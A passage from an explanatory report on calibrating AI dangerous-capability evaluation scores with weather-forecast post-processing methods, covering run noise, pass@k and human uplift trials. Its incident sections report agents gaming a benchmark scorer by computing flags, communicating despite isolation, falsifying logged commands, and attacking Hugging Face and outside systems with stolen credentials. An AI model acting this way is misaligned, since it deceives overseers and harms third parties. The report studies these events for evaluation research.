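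Repeated runs of one AI model in one set-up are exchangeable, like the 80 members on their own, so each of n runs has weight 1/n. (The "best" run would be the one closest to the target, which need not be the one with the highest score.) For runs with scores x₁, …, xₙ, the whole method reduces to

p(y) = (1/n) [g(y; a + bx₁, h²) + … + g(y; a + bxₙ, h²)].

This leaves one shared correction, given by a and b, and one added width, h. The weights are the distinctive part of BMA, but here they carry no information because a tester would know them without looking at any data. They would matter if testers pooled groups of runs that differed in a known way, such as by elicitation set-up. Testers would then have to use the training set to determine which set-up had come closer to the verified outcomes.

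### The spread coefficient that BMA lacks

With equal weights, the BMA forecast has mean a + bx̄, the same form as in EMOS. Its variance is

h² + b² [(n − 1)/n] S².

This is the EMOS variance, c + dS², with h² in place of c and d fixed at b²(n − 1)/n. For the five temperatures in the earlier example, with S² = 5.5, b = 1 and h² = 3, BMA gives a variance of 0.8 × 5.5 + 3 = 7.4.

EMOS estimates d separately, so it can shrink the contribution of the spread or remove it, as it did at Hope Airport. BMA can shrink it only by lowering b, which also changes the centre of the forecast. Jewson (2004), in *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature*, criticised a 2003 draft of BMA on these grounds. He argued that, with identical members, the single number h has to set the average uncertainty, how much the uncertainty varies from day to day, and how smooth the distribution is. These need separate parameters,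 because the best value for one may be wrong for another. The published version's regression slopes reduce the problem but don't remove it.

In weather forecasting, the restriction often does little harm, and neither method is better in general. Baran, Horányi and Nemoda (2013), in *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods*, tested both on an 11-member Hungarian ensemble, treating ten of the members as interchangeable. Intervals meant to contain 83.3% of temperatures contained 83.0% with BMA and 87.6% with EMOS, against 60.5% for the raw ensemble. EMOS had a slightly better CRPS, 1.07 against 1.08. EMOS did much better in *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts* (2020), where BMA's wind speed forecasts were over-dispersed.

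The restriction is more serious for AI runs. Suppose ten runs on a task have a variance of S² = 400, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the target is a fixed success rate. Run noise should add only about 400/10 = 40 to the variance of an estimate based on their average. EMOS can represent this with d = 0.1. BMA with b = 1 would add 360, as though the target varied like another run. Lowering b to one third would reduce this to 40, but it would also shrink a 30-point difference between two tasks' average scores to a 10-point difference between their estimates.

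The shape of the BMA distribution can also be wrong. If each run either succeeds or fails, every score is 0% or 100%. When a model completes an attack in 3 of 10 attempts, for example, BMA with b near 1 and a small h would put one peak at each end of the scale and almost no probability near 30%, the success rate the attempts suggest.

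## What does the scatter of repeated evaluation runs measure?

EMOS and BMA use the spread among forecasts, much of which weather services create deliberately. Evaluators who repeat a run change nothing between runs, so the scatter comes only from the model's partly random choice of words. It measures how much those choices affect the result on one task in one set-up.

### Runs, tasks and set-ups

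Scores also vary between tasks, because some are harder than others, and between set-ups. A set-up includes the prompt, tools, budget and *scaffold*, the software that carries out the model's commands and feeds back the results. Repeated runs of one task with the same set-up don't show either kind of variation. Running many tasks shows how scores vary with difficulty, but evaluators need to try more than one set-up to see its effect.

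Evaluators have to vary these sources in combination to separate them. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to prompt wording, splits the variance of scores into question difficulty, the effect of wording and run-to-run noise. This takes several runs of each wording. With only one run of each, the estimated effect of wording includes the noise, so it is an upper bound.

If a task is simply pass or fail, the scatter adds nothing to the success rate. When a fraction p̂ of n runs succeed, the spread is

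S² = [n/(n − 1)] p̂(1 − p̂).

The spread of ten pass/fail runs depends only on the number of successes. Three successes give a sample variance of 0.23, as do seven, and the variance is zero if all ten runs fail or all ten succeed. By contrast, five temperature forecasts with a mean of 13 degrees can lie close together or far apart, and the difference may help predict the error. Partial scores, such as the number of attack steps completed, can also differ in spread when their mean is the same.

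### How far repetition can narrow an interval

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the uncertainty in a benchmark score comes from run noise. They gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and dropped one problem because some requests for it had failed. Each model attempted each of the other 99 problems five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a short one, for a total of 15,840 runs. LeetCode's judging system accepted or rejected each program.

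Suppose a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ in any one run. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of its overall score is

Var(score) = (1/N)(σ_b² + μ_w/R).

Here σ_b² is the variance of pᵢ across problems, which is large if some problems are easy for the model and others hard. The term μ_w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the run noise (σ² in the earlier notation) averaged over the problems. Adding problems shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the run noise.

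For GPT-4.1, which solved about 60% of the problems, σ_b² was 0.188 and μ_w was 0.055. With these values, the formula gives a 95% margin of error of 9.7 percentage points for one run per problem. Five runs per problem would reduce it to 8.8, and infinitely many would reduce it to 8.5. Running twice as many problems once each would reduce it to 6.9.

Compared with a single run, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The reduction is small because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

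Treating a model's 495 runs (99 problems, five runs each) as independent produced an interval that, for the median model, was about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. The correlation between runs of the same problem was typically 0.74, so the 495 runs carried about as much information as 125 independent ones. The same interval was about twice as wide as necessary for predicting the model's performance on a repeat of the same 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking could not be separated.

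A *hierarchical bootstrap* can estimate the wider interval correctly. The evaluator draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, then draws runs within each task in the same way and recalculates the score. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulations of a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps. Resampling only the runs produced "95%" intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the starting conditions as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks too raised it to 95%.

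Even a correct interval of this kind leaves out shared bias. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, σ_b² is the variance in difficulty, which is unrelated to τ², the variance of the shared bias. If a model succeeds 10% of the time on one task and 90% on another, and a skilled attacker using it would achieve the same rates, σ_b² is large and there is no bias. If the model succeeds 50% of the time on both tasks, but the attacker would reach 50% on one and 100% on the other, σ_b² is zero and τ² is large. Zhou and colleagues could estimate σ_b² from the runs alone because it doesn't involve the target.

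The 14% figure may not carry over to dangerous-capability tests. Zhou and colleagues used short problems and a *temperature* of 0.3, which makes the model's word choices less random than the settings in most studies that draw many answers. Run noise is probably larger in long attack simulations. Claude Mythos Preview had a success rate of 3 in 10 on "The Last Ones", which gives a pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) of 0.21, about four times the average for GPT-4.1 on LeetCode.

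Repetition also makes more sense when new tasks are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the most economical number of runs per problem is

R* = √[(μ_w/σ_b²) × (cost of a new problem/cost of a run)].

On their benchmark, five runs per problem would be best if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. A simulated company network takes far more work to build than a programming puzzle, but each run on it also costs far more, so the best number of runs could be higher or lower. They recommend starting with two or three runs per task, which is enough for a rough estimate of both variances.

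### What changes with the set-up

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of analysis to scaffolds, using 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks for AI agents. It measured the reliability of rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences in score come entirely from lasting differences between the things ranked. Reliability was at least 0.935 on every benchmark for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves.

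More tasks would not solve this. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

V_M / (V_M + V_MS/k),

where V_M is the variance between models, V_MS is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and k is the number of scaffolds. Infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On one web-browsing benchmark it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Six of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the rest had three, so the individual figures are rough. The existence of a ceiling doesn't depend on them, since V_MS/k contains no term for the number of tasks.

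Estimates of how much scaffolds matter depend heavily on which models ran in which scaffolds. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 166 entries on a software-engineering benchmark and attributed 53% of the variance in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the particular pairing. But most of those entries used a model and a scaffold that appeared in no other entry, so the split depended largely on statistical assumptions. The entries where models and scaffolds overlapped give a more trustworthy split of 81%, 14% and 5%.

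In a much smaller test, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the scaffold, and the number of tasks GPT-4o solved fell from 10 of 15 to 6. Run noise alone could change that number by about two, so the test can't measure the size of the effect precisely.

Evaluators can average over a prompt's wording by using many rewordings. But according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the effect of deliberate choices, such as the temperature or the scoring method, shrinks only if evaluators repeat the whole test with other choices. Otherwise, they should report how much the result depends on those choices.

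### How evaluators repeat and report runs

Practice varies widely even among cyber tests. The first four rows of the table describe tests that the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April and May 2026. The last row describes RangeBench, a set of simulated networks from *RangeFactory* (2026).

| Test | Attempts per task | Limit per attempt | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI hacking puzzles, two easier levels | 10 for older models, 5 for newer ones | 2.5 million tokens | Average success rate |
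| AISI hacking puzzles, two harder levels | 5 | 50 million tokens | Average success rate |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | 5 to 15 | 10 or 100 million tokens | Average steps completed, with the lowest and highest run; number of full completions |
| AISI, length of task a model can complete | – | 2.5 million tokens | Estimate with 50% and 95% bands from a hierarchical bootstrap |
| RangeBench | 1 | 300 turns or 1 hour | Success rate |

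*RangeFactory* acknowledges that run noise can't be estimated from one attempt per task. RangeBench counts a refusal as a failed attack, so a low score may reflect refusals as well as inability.

The band between the lowest and highest run on "The Last Ones" is the range of the ensemble, though readers could easily mistake it for a margin of error. Ignoring ties, the next run will fall inside the band with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of runs so far. For three of the models, AISI had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only 5 beyond that point, so the probability drops from 88% to 67% there simply because there are fewer runs. Extra runs can only widen this band, whereas they tend to narrow a margin of error for the average.

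The AI Security Institute's bootstrap bands for task length are better suited to generalising, because they account for the choice of tasks as well as run noise. But they work less well for the longest tasks. The suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Its upper error bar was very wide because there were no failures to show where its ability ended.

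NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gives 95% confidence intervals for a test of the model's ability to write working exploits. To interpret such an interval, a reader needs to know whether it covers new tasks or only new runs of the same tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the interval for new tasks was about four times as wide as the interval for new runs of the same tasks.

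Developers' reports often lack the numbers needed to calculate an interval. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models. Only one result in them included the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials, and none included information on how strongly the trials were correlated.

Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. The card reported four harmful results among 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced harm, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would encounter.

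Some evaluators now let the results determine the number of runs. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, an AISI tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests with 200 questions and ten planned runs of each, it cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% without changing the overall conclusions. The precision it checks applies only to the score in the chosen set-up. A strict token limit could make every run fail in the same way, and optstop would then stop early with a precise but misleading estimate.

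### At least one success in k attempts

The share of tasks with at least one success, one of the two summaries that Irregular gave for GPT-6 Astra, is called *pass@k*, where k is the number of attempts. For independent runs with success rate p, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@10 of 40%, and one that succeeds 30% of the time has a pass@10 of 97%. Pass@10 is therefore good at detecting rare successes but barely distinguishes between moderate and high success rates. Because pass@k rises with k, scores based on different numbers of attempts aren't comparable.

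D'Oro and colleagues point out that pass@k was designed for programming problems, where a failed program does no damage and the tester can keep the one that works. An agent that fails may leave the system changed, for example by deleting a file.

They also show that pass@k can reward memorisation. If a benchmark always starts from the same state and responds in the same way, a script that replays one recorded success per task has an expected score equal to the original model's pass@k. Their script used no information from the screen, but it scored 71.1% on one popular benchmark, compared with 70.6% for the model it copied. On a benchmark with varied starting states, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

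Pass@k would also need its own target and correction, because an error of five percentage points in p changes pass@10 a lot when p is near zero and hardly at all when p is 50%.

### When every run fails

If a model fails all ten of its attempts, the observed success rate is 0% and so is the spread. The standard textbook interval, which calculates its width from the spread, shrinks to a single point at zero. The true success rate could still be well above that. A model with success rate p fails n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n, so the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves

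(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If all ten runs fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%. For five failed runs, the number AISI used for its harder puzzles, it is 45%. A two-sided 95% interval for ten failures would reach 31%. Lowering the one-sided bound to 1% would take 299 runs without a success.

The gap between 0% and 26% matters when attackers are persistent. If the true rate were 26%, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that Optstop guards against this situation by requiring more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

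The calculation works the same way for a model that always succeeds. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on its hardest simulated network, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a technical fault stopped its twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The pass/fail results had no scatter for any of the three. At 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78%.

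These bounds allow for run noise but not for shared bias, so they apply only to the set-up in which the runs took place.

### Clean results and rare events

Kaur's paper asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind about a rare harm. It compares two hypotheses: that a model produces harmful output at some rate p, and that it does so at half that rate. Each harmless trial multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2). If n trials are independent, a clean result multiplies the odds by

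[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

The table applies this to 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Higher rate, p | Clean result multiplies its odds by | Chance that a model with this rate gets a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 95% |

A clean result is strong evidence against a 1% rate but almost no evidence against a 0.01% rate. Ten clean runs, a more typical number for an expensive cyber test, would multiply the odds of a 1% rate by only 0.95.

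Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a given number of trials as the largest shift in the odds that a single result from them can produce. With 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well enough to know.

All these figures assume approximately independent trials, which tends to overstate the evidence. Test prompts often come in families built from one template, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the others. If n prompts are divided into families of m, and results within a family have correlation ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur counts an expert who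 tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last response, as having run one trial.

Improving the test procedure can help more than running more trials. Suppose a testing campaign would reveal a dangerous capability in 90% of the models that have it and raise a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. A campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds that the model has the capability by nine. Doing the same for the 0.1% rate in the table would take about 4,400 independent prompts. The 90% is illustrative, and to measure a real rate, evaluators would have to try the procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. Developers often build such models but almost never publish the detection rate. If the model under test behaves differently because it has recognised the test, a rate measured on the reference model will be too high, and finding nothing will be weaker evidence than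 the calculation suggests.

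## What could count as a verified outcome for a dangerous capability?

To use EMOS or BMA on AI runs, a tester needs tasks that have both run scores and a value for the target y. No instrument measures what an attacker could do with a model, so testers would have to choose a substitute.

| Candidate outcome | What it verifies | Cost and time | How many exist | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
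| Many more runs of the same set-up | The average score of that set-up | Computing; hours or days | As many as testers will pay for | Run noise, which shrinks with more runs |
| The same model and tasks with stronger elicitation | What a better set-up gets out of the model | Weeks of engineering, plus computing | One for each task retested | The stronger set-up may also fall short |
| Expert grading of transcripts or products | Whether the work is correct and the success genuine | Hours or days of expert time per item | One for each item graded | Graders' mistakes and unreliable records |
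| Trials of people with and without AI | How much AI helps that group of people | Up to about $2 million and over a year | A handful | Too few participants |
| Events in the real world | That a model did something once, in one situation | No cost to produce, but a high cost to investigate | A handful with detailed records | Selection and censoring |

### Reruns, better elicitation and expert grading

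Suppose testers forecast each task from ten runs, then make a thousand more and treat their average as the outcome. In the earlier notation, that average is almost exactly y + β + u. Because the ten runs contain the same β and u, the regression cannot detect either. It would give a shift close to zero, a slope slightly below 1 (because an unusually high average of ten runs is partly luck) and a variance that covers only run noise. The resulting 90% intervals would contain 90% of the thousand-run averages, but they would be centred near y + β + u, not on the target y. The correction would predict what another team would find if it repeated the test exactly, which is useful but provides little information about danger.

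Stronger elicitation exposes some of the shared bias. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers spent two weeks improving one cyber agent's prompts, tools and structure without changing the underlying model, and its success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The difference between the old and new scores on each task is an estimate of how far the old set-up fell short. This method can produce outcomes for every task in a test suite, including the dangerous ones, with moderate effort.

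However, the new score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so the "verified" value will rise if another team later finds a better set-up. Testers keep whichever set-up scores highest, so they need fresh tasks or enough repeats to avoid mistaking luck for improvement. They also need continued access to the old model, because a higher score from its successor would combine the effects of better elicitation and greater ability.

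Expert grading addresses a different error, in which the automatic score misrepresents what happened in the run. In ExploitGym, a benchmark on which AI agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, an agent proves its success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data from the system it was supposed to break into. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the scorer would probably have accepted them. Some other tasks were impossible, so failing them revealed nothing about ability. METR discovered both problems by studying the agents' transcripts.

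Its investigation also shows how much work it takes to read transcripts properly. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits to study about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts weren't fully trustworthy either, because in about 7% of those that METR evaluated, the agents under study had made some logged commands differ from the ones that ran, though only on a small scale.

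In biology, graders usually assess a written plan. UK AISI uses AI judges to score laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. It then carried out selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scores against real results. This check matters because AI graders are themselves models with shared biases. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that their automated grader needed a more rigorous test of its accuracy. Even a perfect grade would show only that the instructions are right, not that anyone could follow them.

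Experimental results are a firmer standard than grades, but a model may already have read most of them. In OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a given hypothesis. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics to check the answers. This comes closest to weather forecasting, because each stated probability is compared with an actual outcome. But it verifies only skill at predicting experiments, and 21 results is a small sample.

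### Trials with people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. They had to choose their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

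The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they are a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference of −1.4 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.8, so the result is compatible with anything from a decrease of about 9 points to an increase of about 6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

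The intermediate results look somewhat better for AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the others reached that step. A statistical model fitted after the fact to all the tasks together put the success rate with AI on a typical task at 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It seems that AI gave modest help with some steps and that the trial provides little evidence about the whole sequence.

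Benchmark scores had led people to expect more. OpenAI's o3 model, one of those available in the trial, had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the completion rates before the results were out. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists among them predicted 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in many fields, came closest with 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the rate.

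Computer-based studies had also found large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' average score on a virology test from 5.1% to 27.7%, and across all the tests it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as a group using only the internet. AI help greatly improved written work, but this didn't lead to a detectable difference in the laboratory.

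One explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill acquired only by doing the work. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that bad advice was also responsible. The paper re-examined the DNA assembly task, where the original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Many had requested several DNA fragments, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people had both usable fragments and a suitable method in their final attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

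Some of the others might have failed at the bench even with the right fragments, so 41% is an upper estimate of the success rate for that step. The reanalysis doesn't change the overall completion rates, but it shows that an outcome recorded by careful researchers can be wrong for a large share of participants. A regression would treat such errors as forecast errors. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

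Some evidence already points the other way. UK AISI reports that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rates, and people who use a model more may also be more motivated. Hong and colleagues found no link between the amount of AI use and success in cell culture.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026). A biology benchmark can cost as much to build. METR estimates $0.4 million for one leading example and $2.9 million for another. But testers can rerun a benchmark on each new model within days, and four frontier models came out during the trial. METR suggests running perhaps two trials a year to check the benchmarks, and notes that adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there.

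Smaller trials are quicker but can be too noisy to use as outcomes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with one of two AI models. Those using Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average and those using Beam scored 0.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that was also too small for significant results. Its researchers valued it mainly for letting them watch how people worked with AI.

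The Cambridge trial is also hard to use for fitting EMOS because participants could switch freely among models from three companies and got access to two new models partway through. Its result therefore reflects a changing collection of models and can't be paired with a single set of runs. At best, the trial supplies one outcome for the whole task sequence and a few for the separate tasks. The result also depends on how well novices use AI. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The trial therefore probably underestimates what a skilled attacker could do.

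### Incidents during cybersecurity tests

Real attacks seem to be the most direct verification, and several happened by accident in 2026. The largest began on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack grew out of attempts to trick the benchmark's automatic scorer.

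This was a real break-in, but it is hard to match with a forecast because an ExploitGym score describes one isolated agent working on one task. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, and METR concluded that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. The benchmark wasn't designed to measure this kind of group attack. A tester can count the attack only as one outcome, not as 700 successes, because the agents were cooperating.

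Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, and the company later found a fourth. A misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet during tests in which they were told they had no access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

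Such outcomes can be noisy, as an experiment in Anthropic's September assessment illustrates. In one incident, an internal research model had broken into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript, and in most of the reruns it continued the attack. The incident was therefore only one sample of what the model might have done, and apparently not a typical one. A temperature reading is also one sample of what the weather might have been, but forecasters have thousands of readings and can average out the chance variation.

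An incident reflects opportunity and willingness as well as capability. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. The lower rate doesn't mean the newer model is less able to carry out an attack. Someone who used real incidents to correct capability scores would mistake a change in behaviour for a change in ability.

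### Which incidents come to light

A weather station records the temperature whether or not the forecast was good. Nobody keeps such a record of AI attacks. A successful break-in may leave damage, stolen data or an alarmed victim, while a failed attempt often leaves nothing that anyone would notice. Suppose a fraction p of attempts succeed, and let r₁ and r₀ be the chances that a success and a failure come to light. The share of successes among the known attempts is then

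p r₁ / [p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀].

If 5% of attempts succeed, and 90% of successes but only 1% of failures become known, successes make up 83% of the known cases. A regression fitted to those cases would far overestimate how often models succeed in the real world, whatever their test scores.

Searching every record helps but takes great effort. Anthropic's first review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident there, from January, only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other case as severe. To estimate a success rate, someone would also have to count the runs that attacked a real system and failed.

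Even a complete count of incidents would cover only the runs in which the model had a chance to do damage. A model in a properly sealed test environment can't cause an incident, however capable it is. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident with Mythos 5, reported by AISI, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Safeguards distort the record in the opposite direction. The models in Anthropic's incidents were running without the usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic found that the filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. With those filters on, there would have been no break-in to record, even though the models had the same capability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious users whom the company detected and stopped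 between December 2025 and August 2026. It leaves out the users the company didn't detect, and we don't know how far the users it stopped would have got.

Statisticians call an outcome *censored* when they know only that it lies beyond some point. If a filter stops an attack at step 12 of 32, the attacker could have completed at least 12 steps. Standard methods can use this partial information if the stopping point is unrelated to what would have happened next. Safeguards violate this condition because they are designed to stop the attempts that look most dangerous. The Cambridge trial has a milder form of the problem, since someone who would have finished in the ninth week counts as a failure. Selection raises the apparent success rate and safeguards lower it, so a tester who doesn't know the size of each effect can't tell whether the remaining error makes the rate too high or too low.

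### Calibrated for what?

A forecast is calibrated only with respect to a particular outcome. AI weather models can be well calibrated against a gridded analysis but overconfident at weather stations, even though both outcomes are measurements of temperature. The possible outcomes for an AI capability differ much more. They include the result of a thousand further runs, the score under better elicitation, and the completion rate of novices in a laboratory. A 90% interval for each could be calibrated, and the three intervals might not overlap.

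The corrections could also have opposite signs. If the outcome is a later score with stronger elicitation, the regression will usually shift the original score upwards, because testers adopt a new set-up when it does better. The Cambridge trial suggests that benchmark scores would need a downward shift to predict what novices achieve in the laboratory. Using the upward correction to predict novices' results would make the forecast worse.

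To use a correction for outcome A on outcome B, a tester has to know how the two outcomes are related. Suppose y_B − y_A has mean δ and variance ω² across tasks, and this gap is unrelated to the error in forecasting y_A. The forecast for B must then be δ higher than the forecast for A, with a variance ω² larger. But estimating δ and ω² requires tasks with both outcomes, and if B is a laboratory trial or a real attack, such tasks are as scarce as the B outcomes the tester was trying to do without.

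For now, people fill this gap with judgement. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters gave a considered opinion about how a trial result relates to the real world, but there are no past pairs of trials and outbreaks to calibrate it against.

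## How would the correction be written for evaluation runs?

No published work seems to apply EMOS or BMA to repeated capability-evaluation runs, so the correction below is an untested proposal. Existing methods, such as the hierarchical models in UK AISI's *HiBayES*, describe how scores vary within an evaluation but don't correct them against an outcome from outside it.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) comes closest to this correction. It predicts how often a language model will answer a question correctly, adjusts those predictions using ten answers to each of 1,400 questions, and tests them on another 1,387 questions. A weather correction works the same way. But the outcomes in the paper are further answers from the same model in the same set-up, so the adjustment can't remove an error that all the answers share.

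### The formula for an average score

Repeated runs are exchangeable, so the four-coefficient version of EMOS applies. For a task with n runs, average score x̄ and spread S², the forecast of the target y is

N(a + bx̄, c + dS²).

Testers would estimate a, b, c and d from tasks that have a verified outcome. Suppose for now that b is 1. Then the earlier breakdown of a run's score, y + β + u + run noise, suggests that a should be −β, which cancels the constant part of the shared bias. c should be roughly τ², the variance of the part that changes from task to task, and dS² should cover the run noise.

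In a real fit, b will usually be below 1, because the tasks with the highest averages are partly the ones where the runs were lucky. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, work out the size of this effect for weather ensembles. If the forecasts have no other fault, the expected slope is

1 − (average of S²/n) / (variance of x̄ across tasks).

If six tasks have long-run averages from 0.10 to 0.60, and each has ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the slope is about 0.99. If each run is scored pass or fail, the noise is much larger and the slope drops to about 0.6, so a 30-point difference between two tasks' scores becomes an 18-point difference between their forecasts. This is the right amount of shrinkage for ten pass/fail runs, but with 100 runs per task the slope should be about 0.94. A correction fitted on ten runs per task is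 therefore unsuitable for a task with three runs or a hundred.

### One attempt or a long-run rate?

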